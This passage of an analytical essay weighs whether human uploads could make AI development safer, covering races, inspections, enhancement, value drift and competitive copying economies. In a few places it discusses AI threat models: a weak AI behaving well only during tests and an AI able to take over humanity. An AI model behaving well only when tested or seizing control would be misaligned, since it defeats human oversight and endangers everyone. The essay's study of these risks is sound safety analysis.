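With r = 63 percent and s = 5 percent, a singleton is worth having even if its chance of becoming a tyranny is as high as 61 percent. Someone who considers permanent tyranny twice as bad as an AI catastrophe should accept no more than about 30 percent. But if uploads could reduce the risk from a race to 7 percent without a singleton, the 61 percent limit would fall to about 2 percent, and it is hard to imagine being that confident that any world government would not become a tyranny.

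So it makes sense to try the less drastic measures first. Hanson thinks the best way to keep peace with uploads is to let them live, work and trade with everybody else. He notes that one reason short people don't revolt against tall people is that some of their best friends are tall. Integration would remove some motives for racing, though it wouldn't stop a well-meaning group from misjudging an AI.

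Shulman's joint inspection teams are probably the best compromise. Several rival clans would have to approve each inspection, and the inspectors could report dangers but could not govern anyone. They could begin with the largest data centres, leaving private life mostly alone. This would work as long as building an AI took a great many computers. If a dangerous AI could run on a machine small enough to keep at home, inspectors would have to enter homes too, so the uploads would need to find a lasting solution before then.

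## Would smarter uploads build dangerous AI without seeing the danger?

Smarter uploads could miss the danger, because getting better at building AI doesn't automatically make anyone better at judging whether it is safe. Running uploads faster makes the problem worse unless AI development has to wait for something slow, such as the manufacture of new computers. Making them more intelligent may help safety more than it helps AI development, but perhaps not by enough. Even uploads who saw the danger might go ahead, as some AI developers seem to be doing in 2026.

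### How ability can outrun insight

Someone trying to make an AI more capable soon finds out whether an idea works. They change the program, run it on some test problems and look at the score. Most ideas fail, but a failure wastes little work, and they can try again the same day. An upload running at 100 times human speed could do 40 years of this work in less than five months, if the computers could run the tests fast enough.

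Nobody can safely test how an AI would behave once it could overpower humanity. A weak AI may do no harm only because it is weak, and a stronger one may behave well only during tests. The first conclusive test comes when the AI is able to take over, and if it fails, nobody gets a second attempt. Practice may therefore improve people's skill at building AI much faster than their judgement about safety, so uploads who kept getting more able could build a dangerous AI before they understood the risk.

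In a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) contrasts civil engineers with alchemists. Engineers can promise that a bridge will carry a 30-ton vehicle because they chose a design they understand and added a safety margin. Alchemists couldn't explain why their recipe should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Yudkowsky fears that AI researchers will combine working algorithms without understanding the resulting system, and will trust that it is friendly. Alchemists could at least see that their lead was still lead, but researchers who built an intelligent AI with the wrong goals would have a machine that seemed to be a success.

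More intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it does even something as simple as multiplication. Engineers avoid the problem by sticking to designs they understand, and uploads who built an AI by very fast trial and error would lose that protection.

Some feedback on safety is possible earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which researchers shut down half of an AI's mind, feed it false information or plant bugs in its code, and see whether it still makes good decisions. Uploads would have plenty of subjective time to run such tests. But these tests weaken the AI, so they don't directly show what it will do when it is stronger, which is the greatest worry.

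Uploads don't have to solve the whole safety problem before they become able to build AI. Yudkowsky points out that not knowing how to make an AI friendly isn't deadly if the builders are aware of it. They can then wait, and recognising that they need to should take much less insight than designing a safe AI.

### Intelligent people can miss it

Yudkowsky's history suggests that even an intelligent person can take years to see the danger. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes him as writing in 1996 that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are", and that any later problems were not ours to solve. By 2001 he had written *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work mostly about those later problems. He was presumably intelligent enough in 1996 to follow the arguments he made in 2001, but he hadn't yet made them.

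An upload running at 100 times human speed would experience five years in 18 days. A short delay before switching on an AI might therefore have given a fast upload enough time to change its mind in the same way. But someone who held Yudkowsky's 1996 view would have seen no reason to delay.

An upload would also share the human habit of imagining that other minds are like its own. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil on people who firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. When these people retold stories about God, they described him in one place at a time, doing one thing after another. Other volunteers heard the same stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, and made the same kind of mistake, though less often. An upload could likewise know that an AI needn't have human feelings and still expect it to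 show human restraint.

Running faster wouldn't remove this habit, but it might help with others. Yudkowsky notes that many mental biases get worse under time pressure, and a fast upload would have more time to consider each decision about the outside world. One participant in the online debate about uploading expected to act far more carefully if they could think a million times as fast. That seems plausible for an upload dealing with slow biological humans. But an upload competing with a rival running at the same speed would be under as much time pressure as people are now.

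Another contributor to the debate raised the psychologist Keith Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality. Intelligence is roughly the mental power that IQ tests try to measure, while rationality is the ability to form accurate beliefs and act sensibly on them. A statistician may know exactly why casinos make money and still gamble away a month's salary. Enhancement might similarly produce uploads who are brilliant at solving technical problems but don't ask whether they should be working on them.

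People may be safe from some dangers mainly because they lack the ability to create them. A careless teenager is more dangerous after learning to drive, even if the lessons didn't make them more careless. This may be a problem for one defender of enhancement, who replied that more intelligence was unlikely to do harm because it would hardly make people less rational.

The uploads who enhanced themselves first might also be less cautious than average. They could make random changes to many copies of a brain and keep the most intelligent, but most changes would do damage and leave many copies psychologically broken. Only uploads who could tolerate that would use this method. The first people to volunteer for scanning may also be comfortable with risk.

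Supporters of uploading have replied that people who now like the idea of being uploaded also tend to worry about AI. But even if people who worry about AI usually like uploading, it doesn't follow that most people who like uploading worry about AI. A better remedy might be to upload people whose brains were frozen after death, since they would have little to lose from a risky scan and needn't be unusually bold. Cost could matter even more, because if only the best-funded AI developers could afford to upload their researchers, they would benefit from the extra speed before anyone else.

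### Faster but no wiser

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the debate, argued that uploads could help make AI safe only by being faster, smarter or saner researchers, and that they might also bring catastrophe sooner. He was especially worried about uploads who were faster without being smarter or saner.

Whether speed helps depends on what is delaying dangerous AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designing a safe AI takes 200 years of thought. If nobody can build a dangerous AI until new hardware arrives in 20 calendar years, uploads running at 100 times human speed will finish the safe design in two years, well before the hardware arrives. But if building a dangerous AI takes only 20 years of thought and no new hardware, the same uploads could build it in about ten weeks, long before the safe design was ready.

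| Speed of thought | Safe design | Dangerous AI, if it must wait for hardware | Dangerous AI, if it needs only thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 times | 20 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 10 weeks | 20 years | 1 week |

If hardware is the obstacle, the safe design comes first as long as the uploads run at more than ten times normal speed. But no speed is enough if thought is the obstacle, because the safe design always takes ten times as long. The uploads would then have to put more of their effort into safety. If 1,000 of them shared the work and research could be split evenly, at least 910 would have to work on safety for the safe design to finish first.

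The hardware case is weaker if fast uploads also design better computers, as they could. Suppose part of the 20-year wait is thinking, which the uploads do 100 times faster, and the rest is building factories and making chips, which they can't speed up. The safe design still comes first if the factory work takes more than about 1.8 years. Building even one advanced chip factory usually takes longer than that, so the safe design would probably come first, though by much less than 18 years.

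They could still be in trouble if they had to test the safe design on the new hardware, because anyone else with that hardware could build a dangerous AI during the tests.

The 200-year figure may also be far too pessimistic. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected even a reckless project to need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for safety as for the rest of the AI, unless computing power was so abundant that methods such as artificial evolution took over. If the rest of the AI took 20 years of thought, safety would take at most two, which uploads running at 100 times human speed could finish in about a week. Time would then hardly matter, and the main danger would be that the builders saw no need for the safety work. Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic and now calls for a worldwide halt, so his early estimate is weak evidence that safety takes little work.

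### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, a rule known as Moore's Law of Mad Science. The name refers to Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep growing rapidly. The serious point is that builders can replace insight with brute force as computers improve.

Small drops in the IQ needed to build a dangerous AI add up. Suppose the minimum is 160 today (an invented figure, and IQ is surely not the only thing that counts). About one person in 32,000 scores that high, or some 250,000 people worldwide. After a 30-year moratorium on AI during which computers kept improving, the minimum would be 140, and about 30 million people, or one in 260, would meet it.

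*Creating Friendly AI* contains an earlier and more careful version of the idea. In Yudkowsky's model, the intelligence needed to create AI starts far above human level and slowly falls as computers improve, until the smartest AI project can meet it. The intelligence needed to work out how to make an AI safe does not fall, because that problem depends on understanding rather than computing power. He lists the intelligence needed to accept that safety is necessary separately.

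He hoped that when someone first became able to create AI, doing so would still take more intelligence than making it safe, so that anyone who could create it could also make it safe. Later, the intelligence needed to create AI would fall well below the level needed to make it safe, and with enough computing power somebody might even create one by accident. He concluded that it would be best to build a safe AI soon after it became possible. This counts against a long wait for uploads, unless computers also stop improving during the wait.

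Today's AI fits this description fairly well. Its developers used computing power to build it without a theory of intelligence, but more computing power won't give them a theory of safety.

Fast uploads would see the line fall more slowly. If they ran at 100 times human speed while computers improved at the usual rate, each one-point drop would take 150 subjective years. Supporters therefore expect that any AI the uploads built would come from theory, and that they would understand it better.

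Critics in the online debate questioned both steps. Researchers with slow computers might write enormous amounts of code by hand instead of developing a theory, and the result could be just as hard to understand. Even researchers with an excellent theory of how to make an AI intelligent might give too little thought to what goals it would have.

The argument also works only if uploads become faster without becoming smarter. Raising an upload's IQ by 20 points would immediately give it the same advantage as 30 years of better computers. An upload running at 100 times human speed would experience those 30 years as 3,000, so enhancement could eliminate most of the extra time that slow computers had provided. This is a reason to use the extra speed on safety first and postpone enhancement.

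### Would enhancement help safety more?

Supporters of enhancement reply that making AI safe probably takes more intelligence than building it, so smarter people would help more with safety than with building AI. People who are nearly able to build AI need little help to finish, but they may need a lot to make it safe.

The supporters' conclusion could be right and dangerous AI could still arrive first. In the earlier example, suppose enhancement cuts the thought needed for dangerous AI from 20 years to ten, and the thought needed for a safe design from 200 years to 40. Enhancement has helped safety far more, but the safe design would need more than a twentyfold improvement to come first.

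Another objection is that a problem's difficulty doesn't determine who will work on it. If an AI company controlled the enhancement technology, it might assign its cleverest uploads to the most profitable work. One sceptic thought the size and identity of the group in control probably mattered more than anything except the difficulty of the two problems.

The same sceptic also gave a good argument for enhancement. Evolution didn't design human brains to make AI safe, and there may be many possible levels of intelligence above ours, so we would be lucky if the problem were just within our reach. If it is beyond us, unenhanced humans who build AI will almost certainly fail to make it safe, however long they think about it, and enhancement may be the only way to succeed.

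The argument can't show that the problem is beyond human ability, but it makes it harder to choose between making uploads faster and making them smarter. Fast uploads of ordinary intelligence would be safer if the problem only needs more time. But if it needs more ability, they could think for thousands of years without solving it, while the risk that one of them built an AI kept growing.

How much ability an enhancement adds also matters. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that enhancing people only to the level of the smartest people alive gives humanity no new capability, so it might be easier to find one of those people and ask them to work on the problem. Enhancement well beyond that level brings its own danger. Yudkowsky's first question about an augmented human who turned out to be evil would be whether they were creative enough to build their own self-improving AI. An honest upload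 that was overconfident in its AI design could do the same damage.

The same question applies to any method of amplifying human intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) writes that several people have asked whether amplification would simply produce more clever people to build misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals. The author had always assumed that more brainpower was good, and still thinks it would lower the risk. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons it might raise the risk instead.

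The answer partly depends on what AI companies would do without the enhanced people. If they were about to build dangerous AI anyway, smarter researchers could speed it up only slightly, and almost any improvement in safety would be worth having. But uploads are unlikely to come first unless a moratorium has held AI back for decades. In that world, people might be safe because few of them were able or allowed to build AI, and enhancement would make more of them able to.

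### Seeing the danger and going ahead

In 2026, AI is speeding up both AI development and safety research at AI companies, which provides some evidence about the effects of faster research. The research tasks that OpenAI says its systems can do are well defined, so someone can usually check the result. Safety research includes many such tasks, but deciding whether a much more powerful system will be safe isn't one of them. This kind of help may therefore do more for AI development than for safety research, as the argument about feedback predicts. It is too early to tell how large the difference is.

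The same companies show that people can recognise a danger and keep creating it. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow AI down, but development continued. Dario Amodei called for slower progress while his company kept building AI. People in this position may believe a less careful rival will take over if they stop. They need a way to stop together, whereas someone who has never noticed the danger needs a better argument or more time to think.

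Greater intelligence is a much better remedy for ignorance than for a race. Let q be the chance that the builders fail to see the danger, and p the chance that they go ahead even if they do see it. The chance that they build the AI is then

q + (1 − q)p.

With the invented values q = 40 percent and p = 50 percent, the total probability is 70 percent. Perfect insight would reduce q to zero, but the total would still be 50 percent. To lower it further, uploads would need the inspections and agreements that might prevent a race.

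Enhancement might also reduce p if smarter uploads were better at designing agreements or recognising a rival's bluff. But it might increase p, because a very able builder has more reason to believe that their own AI will be the safe one.

The comparison with AI companies is limited because their employees have ordinary human intelligence and can't show how a greatly enhanced mind would behave. Those who asked for ways to slow down may also not be typical of their colleagues. Their request shows that they are worried, but it doesn't prove that they have judged the danger correctly.

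Uploads could also read decades of published warnings that didn't exist when Yudkowsky was writing in 1996, so they would be unlikely to overlook the whole subject. They would be more likely to know the warnings well and wrongly decide that their own design had dealt with the dangers. Yudkowsky later wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

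## How could human goals be lost after uploading?

Uploads could lose human goals through faulty copying, an enhancement that goes wrong, or competition with one another. Good tests might catch a faulty copy, and cautious uploads could decline to enhance themselves. Competition is harder to deal with because it can cause the loss without anyone making a mistake. If employers copy some people far more often than others, the mix of goals in the population can shift, even though each upload is a perfect copy whose own wishes never change.

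### A copy that seems normal

Engineers building an upload have to decide which of the brain's chemical processes affect thought and which only keep cells alive. One critic in the online debate about uploading warned that they could easily get this wrong. If they left out a process that shapes character because they thought it only kept cells alive, every upload they made would differ from its original in the same way. The critic thought guaranteeing a faithful copy was a problem comparable to making an AI safe.

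That seems too pessimistic, because people who knew the volunteer can say whether the upload is like her, while nobody has a safe superhuman AI to compare a new one with. But friends can only notice differences that have already appeared. Hanson expected models that handled hormones badly to go crazy, which would be hard to miss, but friends might not notice a fault that developed slowly.

Suppose a volunteer's anger normally fades because of a chemical process that works overnight, and the engineers leave that process out of her upload. On her first day, the upload jokes with her friends, remembers their birthdays and passes every personality test. Three months later, she is still furious about everything that has annoyed her since she woke up. At 1,000 times human speed, those three months take about two hours, so she could be in charge of something important before anyone outside noticed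 the change.

Uploading many different people wouldn't help if they all had the same fault. A thousand uploads who never forgave anyone would disagree about many things, but none of them would find it unusual that the others never forgave.

Copying an upload accurately is much easier than creating the first one accurately. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible, and that people could check several times that a copy was identical to the original before running it. However, these checks only compare one computer file with another, so if the first upload was a poor copy of the volunteer, every later copy will have the same defect.

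Identical copies can also change once they start living. Bostrom notes that ordinary growth, learning and exposure to new ideas might give people motives that nobody could have detected at the start. Hanson raises the possibility that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads would go crazy in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. Nobody has lived much past 120, so there is no evidence about what a 500-year-old would be like. An upload who spent 1,000 subjective years on AI safety would be doing critical work without anyone knowing how its mind would change over that time.

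### A brain that nobody designed for upgrades

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky doubted that an upgraded upload would stay sane. The parts of the brain evolved together, and each works properly only while the others behave roughly as they always have. If engineers enlarge one part, the rest may receive signals unlike any they evolved to handle. He concluded that the danger of insanity grows as enhancements take someone further from the natural human design.

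Williams syndrome shows how a change in the brain's proportions might alter what a person feels. People with this condition, who are missing a small piece of chromosome 7, are often extremely sociable, and as children many lack the usual fear of strangers. Many talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and simple problems about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose work Yudkowsky's chapter cites, suggested that the frontal part of the brain stays near its normal size while the back is smaller, so signals from the front have more influence than usual. If he is right, enlarging the frontal part of a healthy brain might have a similar effect.

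The explanation is uncertain. People with the syndrome may talk well partly because they practise the skills they find easiest. Linguists who look closely also find that they make grammatical mistakes. And the syndrome begins before birth, so it can't show what would happen to an adult whose brain changed suddenly.

Medical treatment gives more direct evidence about adults. Drugs that imitate dopamine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease but cause some patients to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. Surgeons also treat the disease by implanting electrodes deep in the brain, and the stimulation has made some patients manic or impulsive. These effects often fade when doctors reduce the drug or adjust the current.

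These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that small changes can do harm, but they suggest he may have worried too much about obvious madness. A patient with a new gambling habit can still do her job and talk sensibly about the news. An upload in the same condition might pass a test of sanity and competence even though her goals had changed.

People may find it hard to notice small changes in their own minds. One contributor to an online discussion of enhancement had taken an antidepressant that greatly improved their mood and energy, but also made them more stubborn and drew them into pointless arguments. They thought a less introspective person would never have noticed the stubbornness.

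The evidence from injuries is more mixed. In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He survived, but his doctor reported that he became rude and unreliable, and that his friends no longer recognised him as the same man. The evidence about his character is limited, though, and he later drove stagecoaches in Chile for years, which suggests he recovered at least some self-control. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school.

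So the brain can cope with some enormous injuries and yet be upset by a slight excess of one chemical. This makes more sense if evolution made it robust mainly against problems our ancestors often had, such as losing neurons and hitting their heads. They never had a layer of cortex added. Robustness could also make enhancement harder, because a brain that compensates for damage may counteract attempted improvements.

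The risk probably grows as changes accumulate. If each change had an independent 1 percent chance of damaging someone's motives (an invented figure), they would have an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 changes unharmed. But each change takes the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved. If the risk were 1 percent for the first change, 2 percent for the second and so on up to 20 percent, the chance of getting through all 20 unharmed would be only about 10 percent. Keeping a backup helps if someone notices the damage before further changes build on it.

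Some enhancements may still be fairly safe. One way to judge a proposed change is to ask why evolution hasn't already made it. Often it would have harmed our ancestors, and it might harm us too. But brain size was also limited because a bigger brain needed more food and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, and neither problem applies to an upload. Evolution also favoured people who raised many children, not necessarily those who thought well.

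Running every part of the brain faster by the same amount should be safer still, because the parts' relative speeds don't change. Hanson observed that evolution mostly left old brain systems alone and added new ones around them. He expected people to do likewise, adding many outer tools while keeping much the same motives.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* explains why the large differences in intelligence between people, whose brains look much alike, don't imply that a slight adjustment would be enough to create a genius. Much of the difference might come from harmful mutations, in which case it shows how easily a mind can go wrong. Replacing a faulty spark plug will make one car as fast as another of the same model, but it won't turn it into a racing car. On this view, repairing every fault in an upload's brain might produce an exceptionally clever human, but going further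 would require new design work.

### Breeding for intelligence

A proposal posted online in 2016 would avoid some of that design work. Researchers would make many randomly altered copies of an upload, keep the one that did best on difficult problems, and repeat the process with that copy. Intelligence could rise without anyone knowing why, and the author thought this lack of understanding would make significant value drift very difficult to avoid.

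Selecting for intelligence could change values because the same alteration might affect both. For example, a copy might score highest because she now finds puzzles more interesting than people. Researchers looking at her answers might not notice that she cares less about her sister than she used to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers create 100 variants in each round and that their ability follows a bell curve. The best of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures how widely the variants are spread.) Suppose also that ability has a correlation of 0.2 with some shift in values, such as caring less about other people. That is a weak link, since ability would account for only 4 percent of the variation in values. But choosing the best variant will still move values by an average of

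0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations.

If each winner becomes the parent of the next 100 variants, and the average variant is like its parent, ten rounds will move values by about 5 standard deviations. A winner's values will also differ from its parent's for reasons unrelated to ability, typically by about one standard deviation per round. These random changes go in both directions and partly cancel out, so after n rounds they add up to only about √n standard deviations.

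| Rounds | Gain in ability | Average shift in values | Typical random change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 250 | 50 | 10 |

In the first few rounds, the random changes would probably hide the trend. Researchers comparing the first winner with the original might find that she cared slightly more about other people and conclude that they had nothing to worry about.

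Whether a shift of 5 is large depends on how much the variants differ. If they differ only a tenth as much as ordinary people do, ten rounds would raise ability by 2.5 human standard deviations, or about 37 IQ points, and move values by half a standard deviation, which would still leave them well within the normal human range. But a hundred rounds would move values by 5 human standard deviations, and only about one person in 3.5 million is that far from average in a given direction.

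The calculation is also too optimistic about the proposal, because it assumes that the average variant is no worse than its parent. If the average variant were one standard deviation less able, each round would gain only 1.5 in ability but still shift values by 0.5. Gaining 25 in ability would then take about 17 rounds and shift values by more than 8.

The author hoped that the uploads would become clever enough to work out how to improve themselves without further drift. This could work if it happened after ten rounds. If it took a hundred, the goals they could then protect might no longer be ones the volunteer would want protected. The author also suggested stopping after a modest gain and having the uploads design a safe AI instead. In either case, everyone able to run such a programme would have to hold back, and rivals would be tempted to do one more round.

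They might not have long to agree on a limit. Each round of breeding could take the uploads a subjective year, because testing someone's ability to solve really hard problems could take that long. But at 1,000 times human speed, ten rounds would take less than four days of real time.

### Between the ideal and extinction

According to the 2016 proposal, an AI built from scratch would very probably lead either to the best achievable future or to extinction, depending on whether its makers got its goals right. Uploads begin with human values and might lose only some of them, so their future could be much worse than the best achievable one but still much better than extinction.

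One critic couldn't see how there could be a middle ground unless a slight change in goals led to only a slight change in the outcome. This objection is serious because a very powerful mind might turn a small difference in what it wants into an enormous difference in the world. The author replied that the effect depends on the kind of change. Dropping a goal altogether gets more dangerous as a mind becomes more powerful, but caring about it somewhat less might matter little if there are enough resources for every goal.

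For example, suppose a volunteer cares equally about friendship and knowledge, and judges a future by √(ab), where a and b are the shares of the world's resources that go to each. An equal split scores 0.5. If her successor splits them 60 to 40, the score is about 0.49, only 2 percent worse. A split of 90 to 10 scores 0.3, or 40 percent worse. But if the successor no longer cares about friendship and gives it nothing, the score is zero, however rich the world becomes.

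The critic found this reply unconvincing for goals that conflict, such as empathy and sadism, because nobody can fully satisfy both. The author answered that most pairs of goals aren't directly opposed. That is probably true, but one bad pair is enough to make a powerful mind cruel. The critic thought selection was far more likely to produce a mind that still wanted to be around humans and enjoyed power over them, but had lost its compassion. The author agreed that outcomes worse than extinction were slightly more likely with uploads than with AI.

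It matters which human traits disappear first, because the volunteer's compassion may keep her ambition harmless. If researchers test only her intelligence, the results give them no reason to preserve her compassion along with her ambition.

Being content after our goals change is poor evidence that the change was good. Some people doubt that value drift is a problem, and a participant in the discussion of enhancement pointed out that our goals change throughout our lives and that we are usually glad, because they have improved by our new standards. But someone who deleted most of their intelligence might never regret it, and few of us would want to do that. Hardly anyone would choose to lose their empathy either, although people generally accept how they change as they grow up.

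### An economy of copies

Values could also drift without anyone altering a brain. Hanson explains how with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her, who will have to start from scratch without the original's job or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Let w be the copy's yearly wage, E its starting wealth, r the interest rate and m the lowest income on which she would be willing to live. She will agree as long as

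w + rE ≥ m.

The copy can start with a debt, in which case E is negative. In an invented example, a new computer brain and body cost $50,000, the investor lends the money at 10 percent, and the lawyer would accept living on $15,000 a year. She will agree to more copies as long as contract lawyers earn at least $20,000 a year. If they earn $100,000 when she starts, she has reason to make a great many.

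A few lawyers who think like this would be enough to bring wages down to near the lowest sum that any capable lawyer would accept, unless they conspired to keep wages up. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of the same woman.

Most people wouldn't agree to such a life, but Hanson argues that this would hardly matter, because investors would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay their loans. He thinks investors could speed this up by crudely altering the brain, as drugs or even torture can, because they could repeat each experiment from the same starting point. He doesn't recommend this, and he suspects that people already differ enough to make it unnecessary.

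The change could be quick. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is willing to give up all leisure, and that the number of these uploads and their copies grows 10 percent a month relative to everyone else. Even if nobody changes their mind and every copy is perfect, they will be half the population after about six years. Six years later, only one upload in 1,000 will still care about leisure.

Hanson doesn't expect uploads to end up as poor as possible. People who copied themselves just because they liked having the copies around would become numerous for a while, then lose out to better investors. In the long run, the most successful uploads would earn the highest return on everything they spent, including on leisure. They would take a holiday if it made them more productive. He thinks the desire for children might be the hardest to change, but raising a child would rarely be profitable when an employer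 could copy a trained adult.

All this requires cheap computing. At the 2026 memo's lowest estimate of $20,000 an hour, a copied contract lawyer couldn't earn enough to pay for her electricity and chips. If the cost halved every two years, it would take about 20 years to fall to $20 an hour. Serious competition of this kind might therefore not begin until a couple of decades after the first uploads, though investors would probably copy the most valuable scientists and executives much sooner.

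### When whole minds are inefficient

Hanson's uploads have hard lives but are still recognisably people. He expects this era to end when engineers understand the brain well enough to merge minds or split off parts of them, and finds it hard to predict what would come next. Bostrom describes that later period in a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers".

In this scenario, researchers learn to isolate the parts of an upload's mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload who is bad at arithmetic can then rent an excellent arithmetic module instead of learning. She might later rent a module to put her thoughts into words, and another to examine her goals and make her decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise them. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking may enjoy it, but they get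 less done and gradually lose ground to competitors.

Each purchase might look sensible, but together they could leave nobody who wants anything. The economy could contain vast networks of modules, some of them much more intelligent than any person, but no conscious beings. Bostrom compares such networks to corporations, which we value for what they do for people, not for any feelings of their own. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological brains as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

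In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on dull, repetitive jobs. Humour, love, games, music and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children, or at least did them little harm, but they may not help an upload whose job is to improve "the eighth decimal" of some economic measure.

Bostrom argues that we can't rely on evolution to keep producing things we value just because it has done so until now, but he doesn't predict either outcome. He admits that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. An arithmetic module might work only with one particular language module, and both might work only with the same decision-maker. Breaking up a person would then be unprofitable. But he sees no strong reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design for brains made of neurons, which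 can't be copied or exchange huge amounts of information directly, whereas software would have neither limit.

Art and play might survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and people may write poems or throw parties for similar reasons. Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Much showing off in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they could reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect an upload's mind directly might also certify her talents with fewer resources than she would need to show them through a poem. And some displays are just waste, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying enormous amounts of property.

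### Hanson's favourable view and its critics

Hanson thinks his forecast is good news overall. More workers would produce more, so total wealth should rise even while wages fell. People who owned shares in the companies that lent money to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. The copies would be poorer than their originals, but they would come from people who preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of raising children. He would rather tax copying and compensate the losers than ban it. A delay would give computers time to improve, and the first few people uploaded could then fill nearly every job before anyone else had a chance.

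Whether falling wages made someone poorer would depend on what they owned. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in shares that pay 5 percent, for a total income of $55,000. If her wages fall by 90 percent to $5,000, her shares would have to become ten times as valuable, and still pay 5 percent, to keep her income at $55,000. A colleague with the same job and no savings would lose 90 percent of his income, however rich the world becomes. Hanson says that governments could compensate people without savings, but admits that political systems have often failed to make deals that would benefit everyone.

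Welfare payments to uploads would be even harder to sustain. Bostrom argues that a guaranteed income scheme would soon go bankrupt if uploads could copy themselves without limit, because their number could double every few days or faster. Even if a civilisation spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while the number of copies grew exponentially.

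A deeper objection is that although the copied lawyers might sincerely say their lives were worth living, investors would have chosen them because they would say so. Most people alive today would refuse such a life, but their refusal would have no influence on a population copied from those who accepted. If we care about how the future looks by our own values, the workers' contentment matters but isn't enough to show that this future is good. Someone who thinks only the workers' own preferences matter will side with Hanson, whose argument then depends mainly on whether the workers really are content.

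Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect richer ways of life for long, even if people who owned property could pay for lives of music or philosophy while more efficient competitors did the work. The competitors might steal their property, or use their growing wealth to get governments to change the law. The owners' values might also drift, and anyone who defected to the more efficient way of life would have many more copies than those who stayed. Millions of people might want fulfilled, conscious minds to exist in the distant future, but each of them could make almost no difference alone, so each would probably spend the money on something else.

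Human goals might survive anyway. Bostrom thinks that if different kinds of mind fought over resources, they would probably form mixed alliances, and some of the people who still valued art and friendship might end up on the winning side. But he would still call it a disaster if those people survived only in a small corner of a universe that unfeeling competitors had used up, because so much of what could have been worthwhile would be lost. He concludes that if competition does lead to this outcome, only a singleton could prevent it.

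The safety plan could fail long before whole minds disappeared. Suppose the first uploads included many careful people who agreed not to build an AI until they knew how to make it safe. If the economy then filled with copies of whoever earned investors the most, the careful people would soon be a small minority. The majority would be excellent at their jobs and used to taking risks for high returns, and they might see a powerful AI as their best investment.

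## What would keep human goals intact through the transition?

No proposed safeguard could guarantee that human goals survive all the way to a posthuman, but several could slow their loss. Engineers could compare every enhanced upload with both the original person and the previous version, and unenhanced people could have the power to stop the process. Such safeguards work best while the changes are small. They would also involve deceiving, confining and sometimes deleting uploads, who may be people with as much right to decent treatment as anyone else.

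### When is a change growth?

Keeping human goals intact has to allow for some change, because people welcome many of the changes in their values. A man who despised his neighbours' religion at 20 may be ashamed of having done so at 50. Whether a change counts as value drift may depend on whether anybody explains it to the earlier self first.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) separates what people choose from what they would want if they knew more. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls the distance between the two wishes short if Fred would readily agree once somebody explained, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if he would find the new wish incomprehensible.

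Uploading would let people test whether a change in values is growth or corruption. Suppose an upload becomes a vegetarian after an enhancement. Engineers could restart the copy saved before the enhancement and show her what the enhanced version has learned about animals. The change looks like growth if she comes to agree, and more like corruption if only the same alteration to her brain can persuade her.

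The test could fail in two ways. An enhanced upload might be clever enough to talk the original into anything, so somebody else should present the case. The original might also not understand a good argument and so reject real growth.

Giving the original person a permanent veto would also be a mistake because they might reject good changes. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He expects something about the distant future to horrify us however well things go. But if only the latest version of an upload has a say, any change that makes the upload approve of that change will pass.

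Yudkowsky's compromise gives our wiser future selves more power to forbid than to command. We should stop if they would warn us that we were about to do something we would regret, but if they would attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, we needn't fill our lives with it. Uploads could treat their enhanced colleagues the same way, pausing when one of them warns against something but refusing to join a project that nobody else understands. This rule does little harm when the enhanced upload is wrong, except in an emergency that leaves no time to pause.

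### Why a mind with one clear goal would protect it

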